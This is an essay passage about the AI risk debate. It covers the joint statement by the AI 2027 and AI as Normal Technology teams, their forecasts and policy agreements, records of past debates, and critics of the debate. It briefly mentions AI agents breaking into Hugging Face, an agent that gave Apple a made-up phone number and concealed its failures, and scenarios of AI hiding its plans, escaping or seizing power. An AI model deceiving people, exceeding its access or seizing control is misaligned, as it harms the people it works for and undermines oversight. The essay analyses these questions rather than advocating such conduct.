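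Each team approved the description of its own view, much as Rapoport's first rule requires, so the statement is a more reliable guide to what the two believe than either team's account of the other. It resembles the opening step of an adversarial collaboration, with Carlini in something like the arbiter's role, but the group did not design a test. The teams say in the statement that they were surprised, but not where they had expected to disagree, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement was new.

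### A conditional agreement

The first two points are compatible because they apply under different conditions. The first is that AI will be a normal technology before "strong AGI", and the second is that it will not be one if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. The co-authors use the term for "humans in the cloud", systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

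With this definition, the question of whether AI is normal becomes mostly a question about one event. Let S mean that strong AGI arrives within the decade, and let A mean that AI breaks sharply with the pattern of earlier technologies. Then

P(A) = P(S) · P(A|S) + P(not S) · P(A|not S)

Suppose both teams put P(A|S) at 95% and P(A|not S) at 5%. If one team gives S a 60% chance, its P(A) is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%. If the other gives S a 5% chance, its P(A) is 9.5%. The teams are about 50 points apart on whether AI will be normal, although they agree completely about what follows if strong AGI does or doesn't arrive.

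Strong AGI within a decade is therefore close to a double crux. Kokotajlo's team considers it more likely than not. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it, and they accept that if it arrived, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. Waiting to see whether it arrives has the same weakness as waiting for an AI to escape, because we would learn the answer only when it was too late to prepare.

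Part of the agreement is also true almost by definition. Machines that do nearly everything people do, faster and cheaper, would almost certainly change the economy's path, so Narayanan and Kapoor conceded little by agreeing that they would. The substantial disagreement is over how strong AGI could come about. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as a property of a system together with its environment, and they don't think a company could create it in the lab by scaling up language models. They think development would need real-world feedback, which would limit its pace. If strong AGI arrived gradually, they think their framework might still be useful. Kokotajlo's team sees current systems as forerunners of strong AGI and expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

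The phrase "developed and deployed" also combines two questions that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats separately: how fast capabilities grow and how fast they spread through the economy. People who expect gradual progress usually think the two rates will stay close, while those who expect a rapid takeoff think they could diverge. The distinction matters because the core argument does not require deployment. A system that a company had never released could still pursue goals nobody intended.

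### Forecasts for the next few years

Three more points are forecasts. The co-authors believe AI systems will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI. They consider it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI will do so on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Yet none would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. They expect that in early 2029 people will still do most jobs and AI will be unable to discover new science independently. They also agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.

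The teams disagree about what the test scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think success on a benchmark is weak evidence that AI can do the corresponding job, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo's team accepts that there is a gap between benchmarks and jobs but thinks it is smaller. They expect that within about ten years AI will overcome failures like the one with the flight, and that something far more important than the internet will follow quickly. Even the agreement about 2029 was narrow, since the median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

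Several of these forecasts would be hard to prove wrong because "possible" and "not that surprised" don't specify a probability, and together they are compatible with almost any outcome. Others are specific enough to compare with what happened in 2026.

The forecast about benchmarks looks accurate so far. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that AI had started to saturate most major benchmarks, although they still counted Humanity's Last Exam, which the statement mentions by name, as unsaturated that spring. They also support Narayanan and Kapoor's interpretation with evidence that project maintainers would reject many of the AI-written solutions that pass the tests of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, and that the reliability of AI agents has improved much more slowly than their average accuracy.

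The claim that before strong AGI "AI will mostly function as a tool" looks weaker. The co-authors added that AI would not be able to work autonomously for long periods. In January 2026 an engineer at the software company Cursor ran hundreds of AI agents continuously for a week to build a web browser. They wrote over a million lines of code, and the browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for ordinary use. In February Carlini himself had AI agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and it worked well enough to compile the Linux kernel. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July are even harder to call tools. The co-authors can still defend the claim because they never defined a long period, but most readers would have had less than a week in mind.

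In another experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an AI agent to build a simple breathing-exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in 45 minutes for about $25, though checking for Apple's reply brought the total cost to about $1,000. Apple approved the app ten days later. But the agent lost track of its login details and gave Apple a made-up phone number. This mixture of competence and odd, concealed failure is close to what the co-authors predicted when they wrote about the flight to Paris.

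They also expected AI to speed up AI research before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so". According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. People can disagree about whether a doubling is dramatic. The researchers measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, the kind of evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

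The forecast about science remains open until 2029. In a second study from Kapoor and Narayanan's evaluation project, agents received the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the results. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the authors rejected the agents' papers. This is too little evidence to show what AI systems can't do, especially in mathematics, where a computer can sometimes check the answer. Much will also depend on what counts as "independently", since people may choose the problem and verify the solution even when an AI system makes the discovery.

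### Agreement on policy without agreement on reasons

The other six points mostly concern what to do.

| Point | What both teams accept | What they dispute or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Alignment | It is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls will work on superhuman AI |
| 7. Critical systems | Current AI should not control nuclear weapons, data centers, tech companies or government decisions on its own | Whether people could hand over such responsibilities later |
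| 8. Transparency | Required disclosure of safety measures, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers | What happens when a system fails an audit |
| 9. Government | Governments need technical experts to track AI and help evaluate it | What officials should do with what they learn |
| 10. Adoption | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | How fast, and for which uses |
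| 11. Secret progress | A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether an intelligence explosion is likely at all |

Legal scholars call this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized". In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) argues that judges who disagree about basic values can still decide cases together because they often accept a result and a narrow explanation for it without settling the underlying principles. Similarly, people can support the same law protecting endangered species out of duty to nature, to keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure species might provide a medicine.

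Sunstein also described people who agree on a general principle but not on what it requires, such as those who agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. He was more interested in agreement on particular outcomes, because a court has to decide who wins. He wrote in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that when people get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

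In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed using incompletely theorized agreements in AI policy to address the divide between people who work on AI's present harms and those who work on long-term dangers. They argued that such an agreement makes sense when the deeper dispute looks intractable for now and a shared practical problem is urgent. The dispute over strong AGI fits the first condition, but the second is less clear, because someone who expects gradual change will think there is more time to argue first.

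Point 11 is the statement's best example of agreement for different reasons. Kokotajlo's team wants companies to reveal rapid progress because such progress could lead to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside bottlenecks to prevent that, but they think the public needs the same information even if AI turns out to be less transformative. The co-authors say companies should release information including capability trends, the constraints they try to build into their models, and the results of safety evaluations.

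Point 10 is more like the agreement about murder. The co-authors call the spread of AI "generally good" but don't recommend "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible". Their agreement on this would not help an official decide whether an AI system may prescribe drugs.

Point 8 is more specific, but it leaves out who chooses the auditors, what they test and whether a company may release a system that fails. Stix and Maas warn about agreements that stay too general. In their example, people could put a certification scheme with named safety tests into practice, but the principle that developers should "ensure responsible AI development" would change very little.

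Anthropic voluntarily gave researchers access for the METR report but redacted the most important evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the information was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own AI research. Mother Jones reports that outsiders therefore mostly can't judge how convincing the data is. The co-authors of the joint statement want information about AI progress to reach the public quickly, but their statement has no rule for when a company claims a trade secret. People who fear an intelligence explosion might even have a reason to accept such a claim, since details that help competitors speed up their research could bring one closer.

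Stix and Maas also call these agreements potentially brittle, because people who set a dispute aside may not know where their agreement will end. Here it may end at the question of slowing AI down. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, published a proposal called *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, the plan would use global regulation to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses illustrative figures from the project's work, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if AI development runs at full speed and about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Anyone who believes these numbers will want much more than disclosure and audits. The joint statement proposes no delay and no cap on risk, and it gives no probability of existential catastrophe,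 the question that divides the concerned from the skeptics.

### Could both teams be wrong?

Agreement between opponents is good evidence only if they might have made different mistakes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about the risk of human extinction, but both badly underestimated how soon AI would do well on mathematics tests. The two teams follow much of the same evidence, and repeatedly rewriting a joint statement tends to remove whatever either side objects to. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two matching independent forecasts would be.

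Both sides may have drawn the line in the wrong place. Strong AGI requires a system to match top humans at virtually everything. A system could be far better than any person at finding security flaws and still be unable to book a flight, and it could do enormous damage while AI was still "normal" under the first point. Kokotajlo's team partly allows for this, saying in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that "normal" never meant safe. That is a fair defense of the word, but a government that prepared only for strong AGI would still be unprepared for such a system.

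### Telling the two futures apart

The co-authors ended by saying they were working together on metrics to show which future is coming. Their agreement makes this difficult, because an event that both views predict can't show which one is right. A writer at the blog Second Thoughts concluded that the two views do not diverge in their predictions until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected in the comments that there would be plenty of evidence before then, although it would need careful interpretation and might include no single conclusive piece. The writer changed the sentence to say that the views do not diverge "much".

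As of November 2026, the two teams do not appear to have published any joint metrics. The closest equivalent is Kapoor and Narayanan's evaluation project, CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which produced the App Store experiment and the study of research papers. Kokotajlo took part in conversations that informed the project, and Carlini gave feedback on the first task, but nobody from the AI 2027 team is an author. In the second study, the researchers recorded their own predictions beforehand, a practice that would also suit a test designed by both teams.

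The AI 2027 team has been looking for better measures too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They estimate how long the excess of uplift over one takes to double, then extend the trend. If AI now makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, it will make them three times as fast in a year. But nobody can observe uplift directly, and Lifland described the team's earlier figures as educated guesses.

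Revenue is easier to observe, but people interpret it differently. In the discussion on Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo pointed out that leading AI companies' revenue had exceeded the scenario's predictions, and considered this fairly direct evidence of what AI can do in the real world. The blog's author agreed that the figures were extraordinary but thought them low for systems as capable as the benchmarks implied, which suggested that businesses were having trouble putting AI to use. Revenue could distinguish between the two views only if each team had said beforehand how much it expected.

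Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) tracks 12 economic indicators and, as of July 2026, reported "no decisive evidence of transformation". Both teams had expected this. The lab chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative early signs, so its tracker might not show a transformation until one was well under way.

### Kokotajlo's changing forecasts

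Kokotajlo has revised his forecasts in both directions since *AI 2027* appeared. In the table, an "automated coder" is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

| When he gave the forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 (median) |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 (median) |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (median) |
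| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that by April they had concluded that the length of coding tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo's forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027 came in the weeks around the METR report, which prompted many people to reconsider their timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

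The milestones differ, so the table does not show one forecast changing steadily. But an intelligence explosion in 2027 is hard to reconcile with the shared expectation that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Unless Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted their views just as far, the strong near-term disagreement that workshop participants couldn't find in 2025 now exists. This makes the dispute easier to test, because a specific prediction of Kokotajlo's will have failed if AI research still depends on people at the end of 2028.

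### Readers and policymakers

There is little sign that the statement changed how people describe the two views, though Second Thoughts linked to it and adopted its main idea. In *AI is not a normal technology*, published in September, the blogger theahura (2026) reduced the dispute to whether AI can do everything a human can do, but better. This is close to the statement's condition, but the blogger may have reached it independently. Others still discussed the original label. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal, and in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) examined the rhetoric of calling it that.

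No policymaker seems to have publicly credited the statement with changing their position. Mother Jones reports that audit requirements are slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. Some of this resembles point 8, but many others had been asking for audits, and nothing connects these measures to the statement.

### The choice of participants

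One objection to treating the statement as a model is that its co-authors were unusually likely to agree. Kokotajlo's team had offered prizes for scenarios that competed with its own. Lifland and Kapoor had already discussed their differences, and dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, noted points they agreed on. Both teams supported some precautions. The group included nobody like Andreessen, who dismisses concerns about existential risk as untestable, or Yudkowsky, who wants all efforts to build superintelligence to stop. Either would probably have rejected several of the policy points.

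This greatly weakens any claim that the wider debate rests on a misunderstanding. It weakens the result less for these two views, which readers had treated as rivals. Two months before the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a "middle ground" between them was hard to find. The statement doesn't contradict this, since neither team moved toward the other's picture of the long-term future. They found only that two very different pictures could begin with nearly the same few years. To learn whether the policy points have wider appeal, someone could ask people who oppose mandatory audits, or who want a complete halt, which of the six they would accept and how they would change the rest.

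## Debates, conversations and refusals to take part

Asterisk published a joint statement by the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams, who rewrote it until all of them accepted it. Most people encounter the AI risk dispute in less controlled formats, such as written exchanges, podcasts and stage debates. Participants in a long written exchange benefit from answering exactly what the other person wrote, because readers can check. A podcast guest does well by being clear and pleasant to listen to. In a debate with an audience vote, the side that gains votes wins, even if it has described its opponents unfairly.

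### Long written exchanges

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, their main subject was whether AI would make an abrupt leap in ability, which they nicknamed "foom". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later collected the posts in a book. Its chapter titles suggest that the two took a long time to work out what they disagreed about. Yudkowsky's "True Sources of Disagreement" is chapter 47, and Hanson's "What Core Argument?" is chapter 53. They debated again on stage in 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, but neither persuaded the other.

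In 2021 MIRI tried a more organized version. Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher, talked in online chat channels while Nate Soares moderated. Soares and Ngo kept running summaries. Other researchers joined later, and MIRI published nearly all of the discussion.

In writing, the participants could correct claims about their motives. Ngo had asked what advance predictions Yudkowsky's theory of goal-directed planning had made. Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo had been raised to expect such predictions from any powerful theory. Ngo replied that his reason was different. "You have the abstraction in your head, and I don't," he wrote, and a successful prediction would help him tell a precise idea from an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky could then address that reason, for instance by explaining the idea more fully.

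### A misunderstanding about one word

In November 2021, Rohin Shah, who summarized AI safety research for a newsletter, emailed Ngo and Yudkowsky his draft summary of their debate and asked whether he had misrepresented them. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) includes the emails, so readers can follow a misunderstanding from start to finish.

Ngo had suggested that people might use limited AI systems to do better alignment research. These systems might be safe because they would not need to make long-term plans in the real world. Shah's draft gave Yudkowsky's answer as "plausible, but seems unlikely", because limited systems would probably never become better at such research than people.

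Yudkowsky replied that the idea was "just not plausible". He also argued that any system able to do the research would be dangerous because the work requires so much power, and that asking for a safely weak system to do it was like asking for "nonwet water".

Shah then explained that he had taken the word "plausible" from Yudkowsky, who had called the idea one of "the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get". Shah's draft had left out "miracles". He proposed saying instead that AI systems that help with alignment research enough to make a difference "are almost certainly already dangerous".

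The new wording changes what would prove Yudkowsky wrong. A limited AI system that did excellent alignment research would refute the view in Shah's draft, but it would refute the corrected view only if it was also safe. Shah thought this point was "a major crux", so a reader who relied on the draft might have looked for the wrong evidence.

The correction left Ngo unsure whether Yudkowsky had rejected the argument or Shah's summary of it. Yudkowsky replied within twenty minutes that he meant the argument, and that he wouldn't presume to say whether Shah had summarized Ngo correctly. Ngo had already said that the summary wasn't quite right. He had in mind a wider range of systems than "narrow AI", and he thought plenty of people would be willing to use even narrow systems for things that could destroy the world.

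Shah seems to have understood Yudkowsky by the end, although the emails include no reply from Yudkowsky to the new wording. The exchange also identified a disagreement. Shah expected AI systems to become better planners gradually, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. Shah remained more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky also objected to the phrase "main argument" in the draft, saying he had only been answering Ngo's questions. Alignment Newsletter's *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"* (2022), the published version, uses "His argument in this dialogue" instead.

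In the conversation that followed, Yudkowsky complained that optimists describe future AI too abstractly. He said that they picture a helpful AI designing molecular factories when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. In a long exchange, an opponent can insist that both answers describe the same system. Skeptics can similarly ask people worried about AI risk whether the AI that hides its plans in one step of a scenario has the same abilities as the AI that tries to seize power in the next.

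### Recorded conversations

Conversations take less work but are harder to check. In 2023 Hanson proposed recording one with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, Aaronson says they tried to describe possibilities "outside the Yudkowskyan doom scenario". Neither man was there to defend that scenario, so nobody could object if they got it wrong. When a reader asked for a transcript, Aaronson suggested making one from the video's subtitles, but the reader found that these didn't show who was speaking.

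Kokotajlo and Narayanan have talked on at least two podcasts. In their November 2024 conversation for Undark, Kokotajlo described AI systems automating AI research and then quickly becoming superintelligent. Narayanan said this was possible, and Kokotajlo asked whether he meant 10% or one in a million. Narayanan put the chance of AGI by about 2030 at no more than 1%, and said someone could more easily talk him down to one in a million than up to 50%. Kokotajlo's own figure was 50% by the end of 2027, so both could call the scenario possible while their estimates differed by a factor of at least fifty.

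Both men said afterwards that they had agreed more than they expected. Narayanan had guessed that they would agree more easily on policy than on forecasts. Kokotajlo called this a bold claim, then proposed requiring companies to tell the public how capable their systems are. Narayanan strongly supported the idea.

Their June conversation, Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025), located the dispute more precisely. Narayanan doubted that superintelligence made sense for most tasks. He argued that computers can far surpass people at chess, but that there may be a limit to how persuasive writing can be. Kokotajlo replied that, by his definition, a superintelligence need only be slightly better than the best humans at every relevant task. Narayanan then asked why a slight advantage would transform the economy.

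Kokotajlo answered with an analogy about a million aliens who are a little better than the best humans at everything, and whose population doubles every six months. Within a few years they would outnumber humanity. Narayanan said this helped him pinpoint where he disagreed. He argued that letting AI systems multiply and act unsupervised "is a choice" that people need not make. Kokotajlo had already agreed that an AI's capability and the power people give it are separate in principle, so the disagreement was partly about politics. He expected companies to lobby for that power by warning about China, and he expected governments to give in.

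One host suggested that Kokotajlo saw a demon in Pandora's box while Narayanan saw another Facebook. Kokotajlo put it more plainly, saying that Narayanan didn't expect superintelligence soon and didn't think it would change the economy quickly if it came. Narayanan agreed. The published transcript attributes each man's words to the other for nearly the whole conversation.

A live show leaves less room for such clarifications. In June 2026, Hard Fork (2026) hosted Kapoor and Kokotajlo on stage in San Francisco, in an episode that also included another interview, a dancing robot and audience questions. After a different debate between the two camps, a blogger who leans toward AI as Normal Technology complained in *On different worldviews* that the speakers had too little time to discuss their cruxes properly.

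### The Munk Debate and its vote

On June 22, 2023, a Canadian debating series held a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark supported it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Each gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of discussion and closing statements.

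| Vote | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 67% | 33% |
| After | 64% | 36% |

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for the skeptics. Before the debate, 92% of the audience had said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organizers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt (2023) notes in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* that nobody outside the organization knows how many people replied.

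A news item from Munk Debates (2023) says that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions, but the votes show only a net swing of three points. Even if exactly the same people voted both times, that swing could have come from 36% of them moving from for to against and 33% moving the other way, which would mean that 69% changed sides.

The vote could also have shifted without anyone changing sides. Suppose 1,000 people voted at first, 670 for the motion and 330 against. If only 536 of the supporters and 300 of the opponents answered the email, and none had changed their minds, the second vote would be 64% to 36%.

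The vote also combined two very different objections. In von Wendt's summary, Mitchell thought AI would remain below human level for a long time, while LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible but expected people to keep it under control. A voter who accepted only one of these arguments could still vote against the motion. Von Wendt, who is worried about AI himself, suspected that the pairing helped the skeptics because LeCun looked moderate beside Mitchell. He concluded that his own side should pair a moderate with someone more extreme, perhaps Bengio with Yudkowsky, which may help win a vote but wouldn't help anyone understand LeCun's argument.

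One commenter on his post thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but moved toward Bengio's position anyway, mostly because the skeptics had said only things the commenter already knew and agreed with. A vote would have counted this shift as a success for Bengio's arguments.

Von Wendt's post also mistakenly gave 10% to 50% as Bengio's estimate of existential risk. Bengio explained in a comment that the figure was for superhuman AI, and that he had obtained it by asking researchers at a workshop for a show of hands. Von Wendt corrected the post. As with Shah's summary, the person being described had something specific to correct because the description was in writing.

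### What an hour with one speaker did to an audience

A better-documented event took place at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for 13 minutes about the danger of extinction. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous surveys taken at the beginning and end of the event.

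About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both surveys for 89 of them. The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Participants chose one of seven probability ranges, and their average answer, calculated from the midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change |
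|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

The last row includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject before. People who said they already knew more tended to change their answers less (correlation −0.38). Only two self-described experts changed their answers, both downward, which is far too few to show that experts in general would become less worried.

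Kestin and Soares report the strength of their evidence as likelihood ratios, which can sound more impressive than they are. They give a ratio of 512 to 1 for people with a little familiarity. Nine of these people changed their estimates, and all nine raised them. If raising and lowering had been equally likely, the chance of this would have been (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. The ratio therefore supports the claim that people who changed their estimates tended to raise them. It doesn't account for the six who made no change, and it doesn't show whether the new estimates were more accurate.

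The study had no comparison group, and participants answered the second survey right after the event, so it is unclear how much of the change would last. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and its starting median of 40–60% was far above the 5% that AI researchers gave on a similar question in 2023. Participants rated their prior familiarity only after the talk, so those Soares impressed might have underestimated how familiar they had been. Soares also helped write the study, which is another reason to want an independent team to repeat it.

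The Harvard survey had no questions about what Soares's argument was or why a skeptic would reject it, so, like the AI Impacts polls, it can't show whether people understood the case. Participants' average confidence in their estimates also rose, most among those who had known little about the subject. All the participants had just spent an hour with one advocate and a moderator, and no skeptic was on stage to say whether the moderator had presented the objections well.

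Even if the listeners who changed their votes at the Munk Debate did so because they really understood the arguments, that would not mean LeCun could describe Bengio's view any better than before. To test understanding, an organizer could give the audience several statements before and after a debate and ask which ones LeCun would accept. LeCun could privately answer the same questions to provide the correct answers. The organizer could also ask each speaker to predict the opponents' answers.

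### Critics who reject the choice of question

Some people object to the AI risk debate itself and don't want a larger part in it. Brooke Borel, who co-hosted the Undark conversation, acknowledged at the end that the program had left out present concerns such as the environmental impact of servers and the treatment of workers. Critics who study these problems see the omission as built into such a debate, because asking whether AI will kill everyone limits the participants to people who say yes and people who say no.

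In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors published a statement responding to an open letter that had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They argued that AI already harms people through exploited labor, synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power. They blamed these harms on companies and the people who run them, and argued that warnings about what AI might decide to do distract from the decisions those people are making now. They wanted lawmakers to hold the companies and their leaders accountable instead of worrying about imaginary "powerful digital minds".

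Gebru and Torres added a history of the idea in their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they trace to the twentieth-century eugenics tradition. They argue that people who promise utopia through AGI and people who warn of extinction share this background, and that both help make AGI seem like a natural goal. They also argue that companies shouldn't try to build a system that is supposed to do everything, because engineers can't test it properly, as they can a system built for a specific task.

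Someone who accepts this account would think that debating Yudkowsky does harm even if he loses. An audience that sees extinction treated as one of two respectable positions may conclude that it deserves the attention, and the debate gives a well-funded movement more standing. Organizers already decide which claims deserve a debate. Borel opened her program by saying that it would not cover claims that the Earth is flat or that climate change is a hoax. The present-harm critics think the claim that AI could cause extinction should also have to be justified before it is given a debate.

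One reply from the concerned is that a danger can be both speculative and real. A commenter on von Wendt's post suggested that Bengio and Tegmark should have asked whether nuclear weapons were also a science-fiction risk in the 1930s. The example shows that some speculative dangers come true, but not how often. Another reply is that an idea's origins don't settle whether it is correct. This is a good answer to the history in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, but it doesn't address the engineering argument. Many concerned people could accept that argument, since they also doubt that anyone can make AGI safe.

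Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the charge of distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. This is strong evidence against a simple version of the charge, that the public has a limited capacity for worry. But Gebru's complaint is also about money, research careers and lawmakers' time, which are limited, and a survey about headlines can't measure those.

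### Accelerationists who suspect bad faith

People who want AI to develop faster have their own reasons to avoid these debates. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen divided AI pessimists into "Baptists", who are sincere but naive, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit from regulation, after the two groups that favored Prohibition. He thinks large companies will use the believers' fears to win rules that keep competitors out. He later argued that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI could have prevented. Someone who believes this may see an open-ended discussion of risk as a harmful delay and a debate as publicity for the bootleggers.

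In the Bankless conversation, Kokotajlo accepted part of the theory that warnings are a form of marketing. He said that AI companies benefit from hype about their products, and that his greatest worry about AI 2027 was that it might encourage the race it describes. He published it anyway because he thought the companies were heading toward such a race and the public ought to know. He had left OpenAI because he lost confidence that it would act responsibly, which counts against the theory in his case. It may still fit other people, including executives who signed warnings and kept building AI.

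Others decline because they think no argument could succeed. In the comments on Aaronson's post, one reader complained that people who predict doom can answer every objection with "you can't prove it won't happen" and then point to the size of the stakes. Another thought that without evidence, the probability of doom was effectively zero. Aaronson replied that anyone can claim to have "no evidence" for something new by counting only cases that are almost identical to it. People who called airplanes impossible knew about birds, but considered them too different to count. The first reader's complaint and Aaronson's both have some force, and naming cruxes in advance would help with both.

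### Links between AI ethics and AI safety

Researchers who study present harms often call their field AI ethics, while those who study loss of control usually call theirs AI safety. Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the two fields are in *Mind the Gap!* (2025), using 6,442 papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the fields, so the connection depends on a few people and could weaken quickly if they left.

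Because there are few joint papers, most researchers never have to write a summary of the other field that a co-author from that field would accept. The scarcity does not necessarily reflect mutual hostility, since researchers usually write with colleagues who use similar methods.

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh proposed a broader definition of AI safety. They reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research and found much safety work on practical problems with current systems, such as how easily they are fooled and how hard they are to inspect. They warn that equating AI safety with existential risk may exclude people who care about safety but doubt predictions of existential catastrophe, and may even turn them against safety measures. The broader definition could make cooperation easier, as could Stix and Maas's proposal for agreements on practical policy. But it wouldn't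 settle who gets research funding, and a critic such as Gebru might see it as another way for a rich field to absorb a poorer one.

Inspection tools are a promising place to begin. A researcher looking for racial bias and one looking for hidden goals both want access to AI systems that companies keep closed. They can ask for that access together without agreeing on which problem is worse.

### When charity is a mistake

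Reporting an opponent's view accurately is always worthwhile, since an inaccurate report misleads its readers. Assuming that the opponent is sincere is a separate step, and sometimes the evidence suggests otherwise. If a company told lawmakers that its systems posed no serious danger and told investors that they might soon escape control, a charitable listener who tried to reconcile the two statements would overlook evidence that the company was insincere.

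Almost everyone in the dispute has some motive that an opponent could point to, so suspicion of insincerity needs further evidence. Von Wendt wondered whether LeCun's optimism was sincere or came from his job at Meta. Andreessen has similar doubts about the other side. A motive explains a belief well if the belief changes when the motive does, but Kokotajlo continued his warnings after he left OpenAI. When critics can't test a motive this way, they can still answer the argument and leave the question of sincerity open.

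A charitable description can also misstate a view, as Bensinger warned. If an organizer politely introduces Soares, who puts the probability of doom at 95%, as someone who thinks the risk deserves attention, the audience will misjudge both him and the more moderate people who do hold that view.

### When one side will not come

An organizer whose invitation is turned down should first ask why, because some objections are easy to meet. Gebru might refuse to debate whether AI will kill everyone but agree to discuss which harms a new law should address first. Someone worried about extinction would then have to argue that it belongs among those harms. A person who expects to be ambushed might agree to written questions. Andreessen's objection is harder to meet, since he might see any event about AI risk as helping his opponents.

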